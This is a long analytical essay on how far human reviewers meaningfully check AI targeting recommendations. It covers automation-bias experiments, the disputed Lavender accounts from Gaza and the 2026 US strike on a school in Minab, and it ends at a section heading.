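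The 8.3 percent figure understates how often cadets ended up agreeing with the machine when it was wrong. There were only two possible answers, so a cadet could follow wrong advice only by abandoning a right answer. When the cadet's first answer was already the same as the wrong advice, the researchers did not count that as following, although the result would be the same for the people in the aircraft. If first answers in the easy rounds were as accurate as in practice, 23 percent of the cadets' first answers were wrong. Adding the 8 percent who were talked out of a right answer suggests that cadets would have endorsed the machine's mistake in roughly 31 percent of the rounds with wrong advice. The same calculation gives about 66 percent for civilians. These rough estimates may be too low, since the practice rounds had no time limit.

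The paper's figures for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right, are 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for civilians, but they appear to have a coding problem. Because "following" advice meant switching answers, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the machine agree and kept the answer seems to count as having rejected good advice. The number of cases also suggests this. If the advice was right about half the time, the 229 cadet cases counted as aversion would be well over 80 percent of the rounds with right advice, and people who got 77 percent of the practice rounds right cannot have disagreed with it that often. The figures therefore do not show how common aversion was, or that people resist good advice more than they accept bad advice.

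The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often is stronger, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. The civilians scored 52 percent in practice, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, but the groups differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before chatbots were widely used. The cadets were volunteers, and fewer than half of those invited took part.

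The cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still in training, while the comparable civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Neither group treated the algorithm very differently from the human analyst. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice, in which case replacing the software with a human analyst would not remove it.

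### Soldiers who distrusted the machine

Cadets have not yet served as officers, and a line drawing of an aircraft is very different from a strike file. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, describes a more realistic test. The researchers built a close replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when the expected collateral damage was high.

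This is the most important evidence against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a computer suggests. The participants were military personnel, the task was close to the real one, and the sample was more than eight times as large as in the West Point study. Kahn and colleagues mention earlier studies that hinted at the same thing, in which American military participants trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how it should be used.

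Distrusting a machine does not make a reviewer good at checking it, however. Suppose ten of the machine's 100 recommendations are wrong, and a wary reviewer rejects 30 without being able to tell which are wrong. On average, the reviewer stops three of the ten wrong strikes and 27 of the 90 sound ones, the same as if they had picked 30 at random. To be useful, a reviewer must reject wrong recommendations at a higher rate than right ones, and a general dislike of algorithms does not help them do that.

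Aversion to automation can also kill people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew trusted their own mistaken judgement instead and shot it down.

The Israeli experiments also tested "explainable AI" features, which show some of the basis for a recommendation. These features reduced aversion and, according to the abstract, encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. Less aversion is welcome only if the additional recommendations people accept are sound. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely.

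Automation bias and algorithm aversion can both be real because they tend to appear in different circumstances. People follow the machine when they are busy, the case looks routine and the machine has a good record. They become warier as the stakes rise. Horowitz and Kahn note this pattern in earlier research, and it fits the Israeli result. A targeting cell could easily show both, arguing at length over a strike expected to kill 30 civilians and quickly approving one expected to kill none. That is a reasonable way to divide attention as long as the estimate of zero is right. But if the software missed a family in the basement, the reviewer will not see that the stakes are high and will have no reason to be wary.

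### From the survey to the targeting cell

The West Point results come from conditions that differ in several ways from those in a targeting cell, and most of the differences probably made reviewers perform better than they would in one.

The point at which people see the recommendation may matter most. Participants in both aircraft surveys looked at the picture and committed to an answer before they saw the advice, so they had a view of their own to defend. Targeting staff normally see the recommendation first and read the rest of the file knowing what it is supposed to show, much as a doctor may see a tumour on a scan because software has marked one. Some researchers therefore propose an independent first judgement as a remedy, a safeguard that the surveys included but most targeting cells lack.

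The wrong advice was also unusually common. The experiment assigned right and wrong advice at random, so a cadet who checked carefully would have seen several errors in a few minutes, and nobody could have grown used to a machine that was right 99 times out of 100. The median cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes, too soon for vigilance to fade or skills to decay. The experiment therefore left out the conditions in which Parasuraman, Manzey and Bainbridge would expect the most trouble.

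In the easy rounds, the picture also contained everything needed to prove the machine wrong. A reviewer of a strike file often lacks such evidence. If the software has attributed a phone to the wrong man, the file may contain only the attribution and some genuine photographs of the man.

Participants faced no quota, queue or waiting commander, so the results look better than they would in a busy headquarters. But no lives depended on their answers either, and officers who know that lives are at stake may take more care than students earning a little course credit, as the Israeli personnel seem to have done when the expected harm was high. Officers reviewing a planned target may also have hours instead of ten seconds, and colleagues to consult.

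As Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, the aircraft experiments could not test errors of omission. In the rounds without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on, so they were never relying on an alarm that might fail to sound. An officer supervising an automatic air defence battery, or reading a file that does not mention the clinic next door, has to notice what the system has not reported, which the cadets never had to do.

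## Were targets in Gaza approved in seconds?

Laboratory studies cannot show how soldiers treat a machine's recommendations in a real war, and much of the public evidence on that comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, software that helped the Israeli military decide whom to kill. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) quoted an officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. Critics often cite that figure as proof that human approval had become a formality. The Israeli military rejects the whole account, and some lawyers and researchers think the figure is wrong or misleading.

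### What six officers told +972

Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of AI targeting tools. They said Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people to give almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It was trained on data about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad to find people who resembled them. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target.

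About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of these people and found that Lavender had been right about 90 percent of them. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. Other software tracked the people on the lists and alerted officers when a target came home, and the air force bombed the target there.

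The claims in the investigation do not all have the same support.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four officers |
| Review took about 20 seconds | One officer, "B." |
| The only check was that the target was male | Several officers, including B. |
| About 10 percent of those marked were errors | Several officers, including B. |
| The army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant | Two officers, who gave different limits |

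The 37,000 figure was the length of the list at its peak, not the number of strikes. B. said the number changed all the time because it depended on where the army set the threshold. The error rate would have changed too. On days when the army ran out of targets, it attacked people with lower scores, and a sample taken at a higher threshold is a poor guide to the error rate among them. The sample was also checked for affiliation with Hamas, a looser standard than belonging to its military wing.

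B. used his 20 seconds to check from a voice that the target was a man. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice meant that the machine had probably made a mistake. This check could not catch what B. considered the most common error, in which a militant had given his phone to his son, brother or another man. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". If that is accurate, his approval of men was nominal in the sense defined earlier, since nothing he checked could have led him to refuse one.

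People who repeat B.'s account often leave out two details. Permission to bomb was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage", so the 20-second check was only one step in the decision to strike. B. also said he did "dozens" of these checks a day. At 20 seconds each, sixty would have taken 20 minutes. He presumably had other work, and he described constant pressure for more targets, but the number of names he had to check does not explain why he spent so little time on each. His own explanation is that the staff checked more carefully at first and stopped doing so once Lavender seemed to be right most of the time. That is close to what research on trust in automation would predict.

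### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian, which had received the officers' accounts from +972, that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a system or a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definition. It also denied using any AI that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one.

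In June 2024, the IDF (2024) published a fuller statement describing three separate human decisions: an analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF also said that a person's presence in Lavender could not be the sole basis for targeting him, and that each strike required its own assessment of expected harm to civilians. The military last updated the statement in October 2026 and still calls the press claims "completely false".

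Most of this describes what the rules required. Some units could still have broken them, and the military has given no figures for how long analysts took or how many names they rejected. The denial about prediction is also hard to reconcile with a colonel's 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. He ran the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, and described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said in footage that Abraham obtained. He did not name Lavender, and he stressed that people make the final decisions.

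*Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield* (Mimran and Dahan, 2024) offered a more specific defence. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, and Gal Dahan wrote that the process +972 described was "very preliminary". They said the intelligence officer's suggestion then went to a target room, where legal advisers, operational advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers reviewed it and at times rejected it, but they gave no number of rejections. They also called the 20-second account "alarming" if accurate, and accepted that automation bias is hard to avoid in intense fighting.

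Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war, made a similar point in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). He argued that critics of the 20 seconds isolate one step from a longer process, but added that he had no first-hand knowledge of how the Israeli military used the software. The air force bombed the men on Lavender's lists at home, and Schmitt noted that a suspected fighter who is not fighting at the time takes far more effort to verify than a rocket launcher.

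### Elliott's reconciliation and Cox's objections

Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher, argued in *Expedient or Reckless?* (April 2024) that the military and the officers could both be right. In his account, the military was describing what its tools were designed to do and how its process was supposed to work, while the officers were describing what happened under pressure after 7 October, when tools built to help analysts became a way of validating targets. He pointed out that the military had not explicitly denied the 20-second figure.

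Elliott's main evidence was the pace of the bombing. The Israeli air force announced that it had struck 800 targets in the first 20 hours of its campaign and 3,600 in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Mimran had estimated that at most 50 lawyers served the command responsible for Gaza, in rotation. Elliott guessed that about ten of them were reviewing targets at any one time, and he found it implausible that they could review that many targets diligently.

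The arithmetic is less damning than he suggests. Ten lawyers sharing 36 targets an hour would have had 16 minutes and 40 seconds for each, and two lawyers would have had more than three minutes. *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024) quotes the Israeli historian Adam Raz, who calculated a peak rate of roughly two targets a minute, which would have left ten lawyers five minutes for each. Sixteen minutes may well be too short to judge a strike on a crowded apartment block, but it is far longer than 20 seconds. Some of the early targets also came from a bank that staff had vetted before the war.

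Elliott's figures also describe a period before the alleged shortcut became general practice. The first 100 hours were over by about 12 October, but Abraham's sources said the army gave sweeping approval for Lavender's lists roughly two weeks into the war.

The length of Lavender's list does not prove hurried review either. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours, so one person working eight hours a day could finish them in 26 days. Dwoskin reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock early in the war. If they had divided the list equally and spent half an hour on every name, each would have needed about 62 hours. Not all of them vetted targets, and those who did also had buildings to review, so each reviewer's workload would have been heavier. But the army had enough people to spend more than 20 seconds on each name, so if reviews were that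 short, somebody had decided to allow it.

Brian Cox, an academic and former military lawyer, criticized Elliott's article in the comments beneath it. He wrote that he had taken part in thousands of target reviews and had sometimes prevented strikes that would have killed civilians. But he argued that the law does not require a lawyer to read every file, because commanders and their staff learn to apply the rules themselves. He also rejected Elliott's claim that a firewall must separate intelligence and operations staff. He said that in his experience they work closely together, which makes civilians safer. Above all, he objected to accusing an army of widespread crimes on the word of unnamed people whose reliability no outsider could assess.

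Elliott replied that Israel itself cites legal review as evidence that its strikes are lawful, so it is fair to ask whether the review took place. In the first days, Israel had no troops in Gaza who needed urgent support, and he thought most of the targets could have waited for a fuller assessment. As for the sources, he trusted the news outlets' methods and noted that the military's own statements matched several of the reported facts.

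Cox is right that the number of lawyers cannot establish whether a strike was lawful. But his argument also weakens Mimran and Dahan's defence, because if lawyers did not need to see every file, the public cannot assume that a lawyer in the target room checked each hurried identification before the strike. His objection to anonymous sources was stronger in April 2024 than it is now, because two American newspapers have since interviewed many more people.

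### Was the account "likely incorrect"?

The most direct challenge from researchers to the 20-second figure is in a footnote by Kahn and colleagues, who ran the West Point experiment. They wrote in May 2026 that early reports of operators having "only" seconds to decide on a strike were "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted. They cite one source for this, Dwoskin's December 2024 investigation for the Washington Post.

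That investigation supports them in part. Israeli analysts could take "anywhere from three minutes to five hours" to vet a recommendation from Lavender or from the Gospel, a related system that suggests buildings and other sites. So they did not approve every target in seconds.

But other passages in the same article resemble B.'s account. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction, and two people told The Washington Post that the requirement fell to one when the war began. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division had attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person said that at certain times staff only had to confirm that the target was male. The same person thought it acceptable to halve the checks in wartime, but said that staff "sometimes cut all the work".

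The footnote is therefore right to reject the claim that operators had seconds to decide on a whole strike. B. did not quite make that claim, so the footnote is not a good reason to dismiss what he said about his own step. Review can also be hasty when a commander has accepted a confidence level. Setting that threshold is a human decision about the whole list, and analysts may then check each name on it carefully or hardly at all. Abraham's sources described both a threshold and a cursory check.

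Three days before the Post's investigation, the New York Times published a larger one, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024). It drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, more than 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. At least eight officers said the amount of verification varied from unit to unit. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. In other units, three officers said, a listing by Lavender was enough. The military replied that this had never been its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

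The accounts more likely conflict because practice varied between units than because one side invented its story. An analyst who spent five hours on a senior commander and an officer who spent 20 seconds on a junior suspect could have worked for the same army in the same week. One of Abraham's sources supported this explanation when he defended the quick approvals, arguing that only senior targets were worth an officer's time.

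The Times also confirmed a different part of the +972 investigation. Abraham had two anonymous sources for the claim that officers could accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in killing a junior militant. The Times found that an order issued on 7 October 2023 allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, and the military acknowledged that its rules had changed. This makes Abraham's sources more credible, though it does not confirm the 20-second figure. The newspapers' sources are also mostly anonymous, so some of them may be the same people who spoke to +972.

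### Could the later checks have caught the mistakes?

The defence of the process depends on the checks made after the analyst had finished. A hurried identification does less harm if someone else examines it properly, but the newspapers' evidence suggests that the later checks were mostly for something other than whether the identification was right.

For many targets, the next step was to estimate how many civilians would die. According to 17 soldiers and officials, officers routinely used a simple model. It divided Gaza into 620 sectors, compared phone use in each with pre-war levels, and assumed that residents of each building had left at the same rate as their neighbours. In a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, one unit's software showed a green light if it estimated that no more than a quarter of a building's residents were still there. The file could then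 go to a commander. Even an accurate estimate would not have shown whether the man in the building was a militant, so if Lavender had marked a civil defence worker by mistake, the model would still have treated him as the target and counted only his family as collateral damage.

Commanders may not have known which identifications to question. A former senior official told the Post that intelligence reports did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources, and that "everything was treated as the same". Analysts could click through to the underlying information, but the senior officers who received their reports were not told its source.

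Even a careful check could be out of date by the time of the strike. Eight officers told the Times that hours often passed between the assessment of civilian risk and the strike. In November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours after intelligence officers had last checked where he was. He had left, and the bomb killed two women.

Target rooms may still have rejected bad identifications. Mimran and Dahan say that the rooms sometimes did, and a lawyer or senior intelligence officer who asked for the underlying evidence could have caught an error.

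### Doubts and evidence since 2024

Noah Sylvia, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, became less sceptical of the early reports. In RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI*, written before the Lavender investigation, he thought it unlikely that even Israel would let software create targets, and wrote that military lawyers had to approve every one. By mid-2024, in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, he thought it unlikely that a lawyer had rigorously examined every strike, given how many there were. He still held that nobody could verify the +972 claims without access to the military's systems. His argument from the number of strikes has the same weakness as Elliott's, but his warning about access remains valid, and Sylvia (2025) noted that the military had still not allowed any.

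Later reporting has added more about confidence levels than about review times. In The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025), a former British army officer with Israeli military contacts said that target officers were apparently content with a probability of about 80 percent. This second-hand figure need not contradict the 90 percent accuracy that Abraham reported, because if 80 percent is the minimum for each person on a list, the list as a whole can be more accurate than that.

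More review time would not have corrected bad data. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the military's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Six officers told the Times that the databases of suspected militants were sometimes out of date.

The argument revived in September 2026 after the release of *NAZA*, a Guardian documentary. In *Global demand for Israel to finish the Gaza war*, Neustein (2026) defended haste rather than denying it, calling automated targeting a necessity for a small country under international pressure to end the war quickly. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, centred on an analysis which concluded that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argued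 that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. These disagreements concern how to judge the practice and do not establish how long analysts spent on each name.

### The record that would decide it

Both sides agree that people formally approved the strikes and that analysts used Lavender to help identify suspected militants. Officers' accounts in three separate investigations make it likely that some units, early in the war, accepted its listings with little or no further checking. The evidence for the 20-second figure is weaker because it is one officer's estimate of the time he spent on each target at one stage, and it should not be treated as an average for the Israeli military.

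The main dispute is over how common the 20-second checks were and whether anybody caught the errors afterwards. Investigators could answer both questions from the military's internal records, if it kept them. The most useful records would cover the men Lavender marked between late October 2023, when the alleged approval took effect, and the ceasefire of 24 November. For each man, investigators would need his score, the threshold that day, the times an analyst opened and closed his file, the evidence the analyst looked at, and the decision at each later stage. They could then compare units to see whether the checks were one officer's routine or a general practice.

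The same records would show whether superiors overruled analysts who relied on Lavender alone, as the military claims. Three officers say that some units relied on it alone. If the safeguard worked, those units' files should include cases in which a superior sent the name back. No such files appear to have become public by early December 2026.

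## What is known about human review in the 2026 US strikes on Iran?

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces planned their strikes with the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. US officials said that people approved the targets, as Israeli officials had said about Gaza. They have not published figures on how long approval took or how often reviewers rejected a target. Most of the evidence on human review comes from one mistaken strike, on a primary school in the southern town of Minab.

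### Where a person clicks in Maven

A Maven user can go from a satellite image to a strike order on one screen. CSIS reconstructed this sequence from public demonstrations, a recent book and unpublished Palantir documents.

1. The software gathers drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. The version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign against Iran, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
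2. Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around each potential target. Analysts have to check the labels.
3. A user clicks on a detection to select it as a target.
4. An algorithm ranks the aircraft and other forces that could attack it. The user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, and picks one.
5. The user orders the strike and watches the result.

A person therefore clicks at least four times, to confirm a label, select a target, choose a weapon and give the order. They may think for an hour before any of these clicks, or not at all. The legal advice and the estimate of civilian casualties have to come after the target is selected and before the order is given.

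Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify its top-priority targets in Iran and to help choose the weapons. It is less clear how many of the targets the software found. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits Claude, the Anthropic language model built into Maven, with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. CSIS says only that Maven helped US forces strike that many. This weaker claim is safer, because much of an opening attack falls on fixed sites that people listed long before. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets.

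A building on an old list skips the yellow box. A former senior defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that specialised analysts designate such a building years in advance, with layers of oversight, and that it might not be reviewed again until a commander considers a strike. If so, the most important human judgement, what the building is, may be ten years old when somebody clicks to order the attack.

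### Fast, but at what?

In May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled strikes on "upwards of 13,000 targets" in "just weeks" (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Over 38 days, that total for the campaign would average about 14 targets an hour, a third of the first day's rate of about 42.

If one commander's post, staffed around the clock, had approved every target, it would have had a little over four minutes for each at the average rate and less than a minute and a half on the first day. Twenty reviewers sharing the work would each have had 84 minutes per target at the average rate and 29 minutes on the first day. The rate of bombing is a poor guide to the rate of review, though, because the totals leave out rejected targets and staff could have reviewed the fixed sites weeks before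 the war.

Stanley also wrote that the software had helped to "compress targeting timelines from days into seconds", and that CENTCOM now needed hours instead of weeks to synchronise targeting. These claims must describe different processes. Synchronising presumably means settling which unit strikes what, and when, across a whole region. The seconds may cover the time from choosing a target to choosing a weapon, but Stanley did not say when that period starts or ends. Bloomberg's sources said that work on lists of proposed targets had shrunk from hours to minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

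None of the three figures measures review time. Suppose an analyst studied a radar station for two hours in January, a commander spent five minutes confirming it the day before the war, and Maven matched it to a missile in ten seconds. An official could truthfully say that targeting took seconds, whether or not anyone had opened the file. Review would be limited to seconds only if all of it had to happen within the measured time, as it might for a rocket launcher that a drone first spotted that morning. Stanley did not distinguish launchers from radar stations.

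*Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, a short news summary from Particle.news, reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and insisted that humans gave the approval. There is no good reason to doubt that they did, but the events at Minab show how little we can conclude from that assurance.

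### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school during classes. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports the local prosecutor's final count of 156 dead. They were 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child.

Other counts differ. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, a toll CNN's Cohen repeated in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Iranian officials put the total above 175, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) matched some names on lists of the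 dead to details on body bags and caskets. The prosecutor's and the UN mission's counts are among the latest and differ by only one, so they are probably the best guide. By any of these counts, the strike killed more civilians than any other single US attack since 1991, when American forces mistakenly bombed a shelter in Iraq and killed more than 400.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2013 showed a single compound. Three years later, a fence separated the school from the rest of the compound and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article summarising Bloomberg's investigation,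 says that a satellite image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings by 2018. The school also had a website, and Albergotti notes that it appeared in Iranian business listings.

An American intelligence analyst also recorded the changes at the site in 2019, but the digital tool they used had no link to the official target database. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late. In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Senator Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

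CENTCOM officers then created the strike coordinates from the outdated data, which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had supplied. They should have had at least one more chance to catch the mistake. According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers would normally have checked the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the attack and sent anything odd for a computer comparison of old and new images. US doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether CENTCOM vetted the targets.

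According to Common Dreams' summary of a July CNN report, senior officers received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab adds that the alerts were part of the platform that staff used to develop the targets. Commanders went ahead anyway, which two of CNN's three sources attributed to "expediency", because the commanders did not want to hold up the target lists at the start of the war.

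### What the inquiry reportedly found

By 11 March a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault for the mistake. The Washington Post's sources said the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list (republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). President Trump had first said that Iran was responsible, and in late June he was still saying that he didn't think "it was us".

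The fullest account of the inquiry is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, which relied on officials involved in the unreleased review. They blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. They said records still labelled the school a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven then included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day. Some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. No civilian-harm specialist assessed the site either; the Pentagon had ended its main programme for reducing such harm in 2025 (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*).

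Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. This suggests that such a check was feasible, but not that Palantir had ever promised one, though Erfan treats the change as a tacit admission. The important question for human review is whether anyone had told CENTCOM's staff that the software did not check the age of its data, and no published account answers it. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI for the strike, overstates the evidence, because the Pentagon has published no findings and Bloomberg's sources named AI as one cause among several.

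The UN mission, which also reported in September, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of "making a civilian object the object of an attack". The mission described the school as "clearly identifiable" and considered the failure to correct its outdated entry more serious than simple negligence. The State Department dismissed the report as not credible.

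### Bad data, haste or misplaced trust?

Albergotti argued in March, before most of the other reporting, that bad data was to blame. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, said that analysts had put the compound on a target list in the ordinary way and missed that its use had changed. A reviewer with only old images would have had little reason to doubt the entry, so spending an hour on the file instead of ten seconds would not have changed the result. The site's history supports this, since reviewers passed the building repeatedly in peacetime, when they were presumably under much less pressure.

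Shared software can make such an error harder to catch. Stanley praised Maven as a "single-pane-of-glass" for everyone from the operator in the field to the president. Sharing one view prevents a lot of confusion, but it also means that everyone sees the same mistake if an entry is wrong.

If CNN's sources are right about the warnings, bad data does not fully explain the strike on the school. A reviewer who knows that a file is years old has a reason to doubt it even when nothing in it looks odd. The obvious response was to ask for a recent photograph, since a playground had been visible from above since at least 2018. Heeding the warning would probably have saved the school, although reading the old file more slowly would probably have changed nothing. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify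 its intelligence.

Haste therefore mattered, though in a different way from the 20-second checks that one Israeli officer described. According to CNN's sources, commanders cut the re-vetting. No source reports how long anyone spent on the Minab entry. A naval base cannot move, and the United States and Israel chose the day the war began, so the deadline came from the plan of attack. Commanders might answer that a delay would have lost them the element of surprise.

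Rechecking the targets need not have taken long. If comparing an old image with a new one took half an hour, 20 analysts could have covered 1,000 targets in 25 hours each, or about three working days. It might have taken far longer, because some changes in how a site is used can't be seen from above and nobody has said how many entries carried a warning. The New Arab reports that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes. Even so, commanders could have held back the sites nobody had rechecked and struck the others first.

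The evidence for misplaced trust is harder to assess. Staff who took the lack of a warning in Maven as an all-clear would have made an error of omission, which the aircraft surveys could not test. CNN's sources, however, say that a system did give warnings. Perhaps the alerts were in the intelligence databases and never appeared in Maven, or senior commanders saw them and the staff below did not. But the former official quoted by Reader Supported News said that the agencies build their target databases on Maven. If that is right, the two accounts are hard to reconcile, and one may be wrong or incomplete.

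Nearly all of this comes from unnamed people, some of whom may have an institution to protect. DIA supplied the data, CENTCOM approved the strike and Palantir built the software, and each would look better if another were at fault. On the present evidence, the outdated entry was the underlying cause of the mistake, and the decision to go ahead without re-vetting is the best-supported reason nobody caught it in time. Reliance on Maven may have contributed, but only the inquiry's records can show how much.

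David Petraeus, a retired US Army general, said in October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting and a human had made the final decision. Nothing reported so far contradicts him. Military experts told Albergotti that the site would have come off the target list if anyone had identified it as a school, so the approval was probably not entirely nominal. But if CNN's sources are right, the approval did not depend on how old the file was.

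### What Congress could find out

Members of Congress appear to have learned more about Minab from journalists than from the Pentagon. In March, more than 120 Democrats asked Hegseth what role AI was playing in choosing targets. Cooper testified in May that the investigation was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. In a written statement that month, Stanley gave the total number of targets struck but did not mention the school or how many proposed targets reviewers had rejected.

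A general from outside CENTCOM led the inquiry and submitted a first version in April, according to lawmakers. CENTCOM then kept it. Cohen reported in July that only a handful of officers could see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators. Commanders had also not ordered the last stage of the usual damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources called that omission unprecedented for a strike of this importance. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage, and attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of potential missteps.

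On 13 July more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified version of the findings within a week. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. Eleven days later Kaine asked Hegseth how analysts can report doubts about a target, what happens after they do, and why the school stayed on the list. He wanted answers by 14 August, but none appear to be public. Trump told Fox News that he did not think there could be a conclusive report.

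Representative Jason Crow wrote on 13 October to ask when the report would be released. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that it had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November. A month after the elections, the report still does not appear to be public. Congress has no published answer on who approved the target, whether that person saw the warning about its age, or whether anyone carried out the optional vetting.

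## Do quotas and pressure for speed cause nominal approval?

According to two of CNN's sources, commanders went ahead at Minab without rechecking old intelligence because they did not want to delay the target lists. That decision need not have involved any trust in software. It suggests an organisational explanation for nominal approval, in which reviewers sign because their superiors judge the unit by its output, and might do so even if they completely distrust the machine.

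### "Bring us more targets"

The most direct evidence of this pressure comes from Israeli targeting staff. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in late 2023, quotes an officer from the military's targets division who said staff worked from a checklist and had no time to look deeply into a target. The officer added that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". A former intelligence officer said someone looked at each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it.

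The officers who described Lavender a few months later gave similar accounts, which the American news site Truthout summarised. B., the source of the 20-second figure, said superiors shouted at the staff to bring them more targets. On days when too few people scored above the threshold, the staff lowered it and attacked people who scored above the new one. Another officer once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system, without orders, because the number of attacks had fallen. The officer later thought this was a serious decision to have made alone.

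### From 50 targets a year to 100 a day

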